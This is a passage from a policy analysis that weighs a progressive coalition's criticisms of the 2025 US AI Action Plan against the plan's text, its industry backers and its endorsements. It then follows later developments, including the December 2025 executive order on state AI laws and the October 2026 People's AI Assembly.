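- **Infrastructure** (8 objectives) covers faster permits for data centers and chip factories, a larger electricity grid, and cybersecurity.
- **International diplomacy and security** (7 objectives) covers exporting American AI to allies, tightening export controls on chips, and testing the most capable models for national security risks.

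The plan's first recommended action was for OSTP to issue another request for information, asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. Anyone who wanted more regulation would again have to dispute the question's premise.

President Trump signed three executive orders the same day to put parts of the plan into effect. One speeds up federal permits for data centers and the power plants that supply them. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting American chips, software and models as a package. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies not to buy language models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

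### How the plan compared with the coalition's predictions

The coalition was right about the general direction of the administration's plan, but few of its predictions were specific enough to check. In the release, the AI Now Institute said the plan would create "a false choice between safety and innovation" and the administration would use it to celebrate the expansion of the AI industry. Individual members and press reports had been more specific.

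As the groups had expected, the White House recommended looser environmental rules for data centers, including exempting some categories of project from detailed environmental review. It also recommended making federal land available for construction and promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, points out that the plan's energy section promotes geothermal and nuclear power but leaves out solar and wind.

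Some members had also expected pressure on the states, the subject of Demand Progress' letter of 23 July. An action plan can't override state laws, so the White House recommended that agencies with "AI-related discretionary funding programs" consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but didn't define the term. According to TechTarget, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports complained that states couldn't tell which funds were at risk.

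Coalition members overstated this provision somewhat. Myers West told Hendrix that the plan didn't clearly limit the condition to AI funding, although its recommendation to agencies does limit it that way. Gerety of the Athena Coalition spoke of a "bar against any state regulation", but a state could keep its law and risk losing the grant. Gerety argued more persuasively that many states were desperate for investment and already losing federal money, so even a vague threat might deter them from protecting water supplies or electricity customers.

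In the plan's most aggressive proposal on consumer protection, the White House recommended reviewing every Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation begun under President Biden to find legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted to reopen past FTC orders and settlements that had the same effect. The release did not predict this proposal; the closest it came was a complaint from J.B. Branch of Public Citizen that the administration was "gutting oversight". IAPP found the proposal surprising and noted that changing a settlement is complicated and requires a court's involvement.

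The White House described its approach to jobs as "worker-first". It recommended more training in AI skills, guidance to let employers pay for this training tax-free, and a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work. Gerety called this "very thin" because it left out unions and relied on agencies that the administration had gutted. Myers West called it "a feint at economic populism" and wanted workers to decide whether and how employers introduce AI.

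They were right that the proposals give workers no such power. But the training had support outside the White House. IAPP found "countless" requests for AI education in the comments, including from Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon and Google.

A few parts of the plan did not fit the coalition's forecast well. For example, the White House objected to startups and academics often needing long contracts with the largest cloud companies to get enough computing power. The Open Markets Institute had made a similar complaint, but the White House proposed a financial market in computing power rather than limits on the dominant companies.

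### Was the plan written by and for the technology industry?

AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*, an excerpt from a news story about the published plan, quotes Myers West saying the plan "was written by and for tech billionaires". The coalition's release had used almost the same words before anyone in the coalition could read the plan, so the phrase is not much of a judgment on the text. It may still be true, though the claim that tech billionaires wrote the plan is harder to defend than the claim that it was written for them.

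Myers West told Hendrix that the plan had three authors: David Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director. Sacks and Kratsios signed it, but the third signatory was Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, not Vought. Vought may well have had a say, since Executive Order 14179 required the three signatories to coordinate with his office and the plan gives that office the lead in repealing regulations.

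The other two do have industry ties. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, a company with defense customers. Ball, who did most of the writing, had a background in think tanks and universities. So people close to the industry oversaw the plan, but companies did not write it.

Companies got much of what they had requested. According to CSET, the popular recommendations that made it into the plan included open models, faster permits, pressure on state laws, better data center security and research into how models work. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own comment. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors, which is not an AI developer, said much the same about its comment.

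IAPP compared the plan with the organizations' comments to identify which requests it granted, which ideas came mainly from the administration, and which common requests it left out. The plan granted requests on training, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and business. IAPP classed the campaign against "woke AI" as mainly the administration's idea because only a few organizations had made it a priority. Myers West attributed that campaign to Sacks and the right wing of Silicon Valley. That may be correct, but it would make the plan more the work of one political faction in the industry than of the industry as a whole.

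IAPP also treated the pressure on states as the administration's own continuation of the moratorium fight, while CSET linked it to companies' complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws. Both could be right, since companies had asked for a national law that would override state laws, and the administration did what it could without Congress.

The plan's omissions are also mixed evidence. IAPP found three common requests missing: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. The lack of guardrails suited companies that wanted fewer rules. The lack of copyright guidance disappointed the thousands of individuals who had written about it, but it also left AI developers without written assurance that they could train on copyrighted work, though Trump took their side in his speech that day. The plan also omits immigration, which Google and many others had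 stressed was important for recruiting talent. CSET suggests that this was because skilled immigration divides Trump's supporters.

"For the technology industry" fairly describes much of the plan, especially the sections on regulation and data centers. It fits the export controls less well, since they restrict what chip companies can sell.

### Praise for the plan

The day after the release, the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 50 endorsements. It opens by reporting that the technology industry had "immediately hailed" the plan. Most of the endorsers are technology companies, investors or their trade associations, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, xAI and the Data Center Coalition.

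The list also includes supporters from outside the technology industry, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, manufacturers, realtors, the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank) and American Beverage, which represents soft drink makers. This suggests that the plan appealed to more than technology companies, but it doesn't show support from the people the coalition claimed to speak for. The closest to a labor group on the list is the Oil and Gas Workers Association, which welcomed the demand for natural gas.

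The energy companies' praise also lends some support to the coalition's unexplained reference to "Big Oil". Chevron's chief executive said his company was ready to help power AI, and the National Mining Association was pleased that the administration would protect coal plants.

The White House chose these statements, so the list can't measure opinion in general. A few are also less enthusiastic than the title suggests. Amazon supports "consistent standards" for AI but doesn't mention the plan. Anthropic praises the plan but asks for strong export controls and attention to catastrophic risks.

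CSET independently described early reaction to the administration's plan as "largely positive". Ball told Statecraft that the plan was "well received", which surprised him because he had expected critics to call it reckless whatever it contained. He said the good reception gave the plan prestige inside the administration, and more agencies then wanted OSTP's advice on carrying it out. If he is right, the coalition's criticism did not make officials noticeably more reluctant to act on the plan.

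### What the launch could have changed

The launch came too late to affect the text, which had been close to final since late April. The comments some members filed in March had a better chance of influencing the plan.

The launch had a much clearer effect on press coverage. IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) contrasted the coalition's charge that the plan was "written by Big Tech interests" with praise from the Chamber of Commerce. The coalition had made that charge the day before the plan came out, so readers learned more about who objected than about which recommendations they objected to.

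Any effect on Congress is harder to find. Myers West told Hendrix on 23 July that she feared the moratorium would return in the fall. That fall, Republican leaders in the House tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, then gave up in early December. Many organizations, state officials and some Republicans opposed the measure, and no public evidence separates the coalition's influence from theirs.

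### After the launch

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some remaining federal broadband money. This went considerably further than the July plan, which had only recommended that agencies consider state AI rules when awarding funds.

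The coalition made no traceable joint response to the order. The 38 members who signed Demand Progress' July letter had already opposed federal preemption, so they probably opposed the order too. But AI Now's list of its announcements, which appears with AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, includes nothing about the order between a report launch on 8 December and staff news on 27 February 2026.

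According to the same list, Kak spoke at the United Nations in September 2025, AI Now held a panel for organizers on stopping data center expansion that December, and a senior fellow testified to a House subcommittee on worker protections in June 2026. AI Now did not present any of this as the coalition's work in its announcements. The coalition may have grown, based on Civic Tech Field Guide's later figure, but that wouldn't show that the groups were working together.

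Two coalition members, the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, though their signatures alone don't make it a continuation of the coalition's work. Its other endorsers included the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The declaration therefore had a much wider political range than the coalition, whose members were mostly progressive.

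The People's AI Assembly, held on 19 October 2026 at Webster Hall, a concert venue in New York, is the event that most resembles a follow-up to the launch. The registration page, AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union's *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*, lists only those two organizations as hosts and More Perfect Union's events arm as the payer. More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, is not on the coalition's published membership list. AI Now Institute's *Press* page also describes the Assembly as the two hosts' event and doesn't mention the coalition.

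Brian Merchant, whose newsletter had joined the coalition, was AI Now's journalist in residence by then and wrote about the evening. Other coalition members may have helped or attended. But the evidence shows only that AI Now organized both efforts, and the similar names are not enough to call the Assembly a coalition event.

The Assembly drew a large crowd, and its speakers included the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy and the former FTC chair Lina Khan. Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*, described a line around the block and an audience that booed a video of technology executives. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, agreed on stage to press Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill that state legislators had already passed.

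Hochul had paused new data centers that use more than 50 megawatts until the state finished an environmental review. The bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts, write the pause into law, and set renewable energy and labor standards for data centers above 5 megawatts. Ball had told Statecraft in 2025 that opposition to AI would mostly be local resistance to data centers, not new regulation. The opposition did focus on data centers, but in New York it had produced a statewide rule.

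The argument about China had changed little since Kak predicted it on the eve of the federal plan. In September 2026, Trump wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centers, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Mamdani complained at the Assembly that talk of an arms race with China pushed "humanistic concern" aside.
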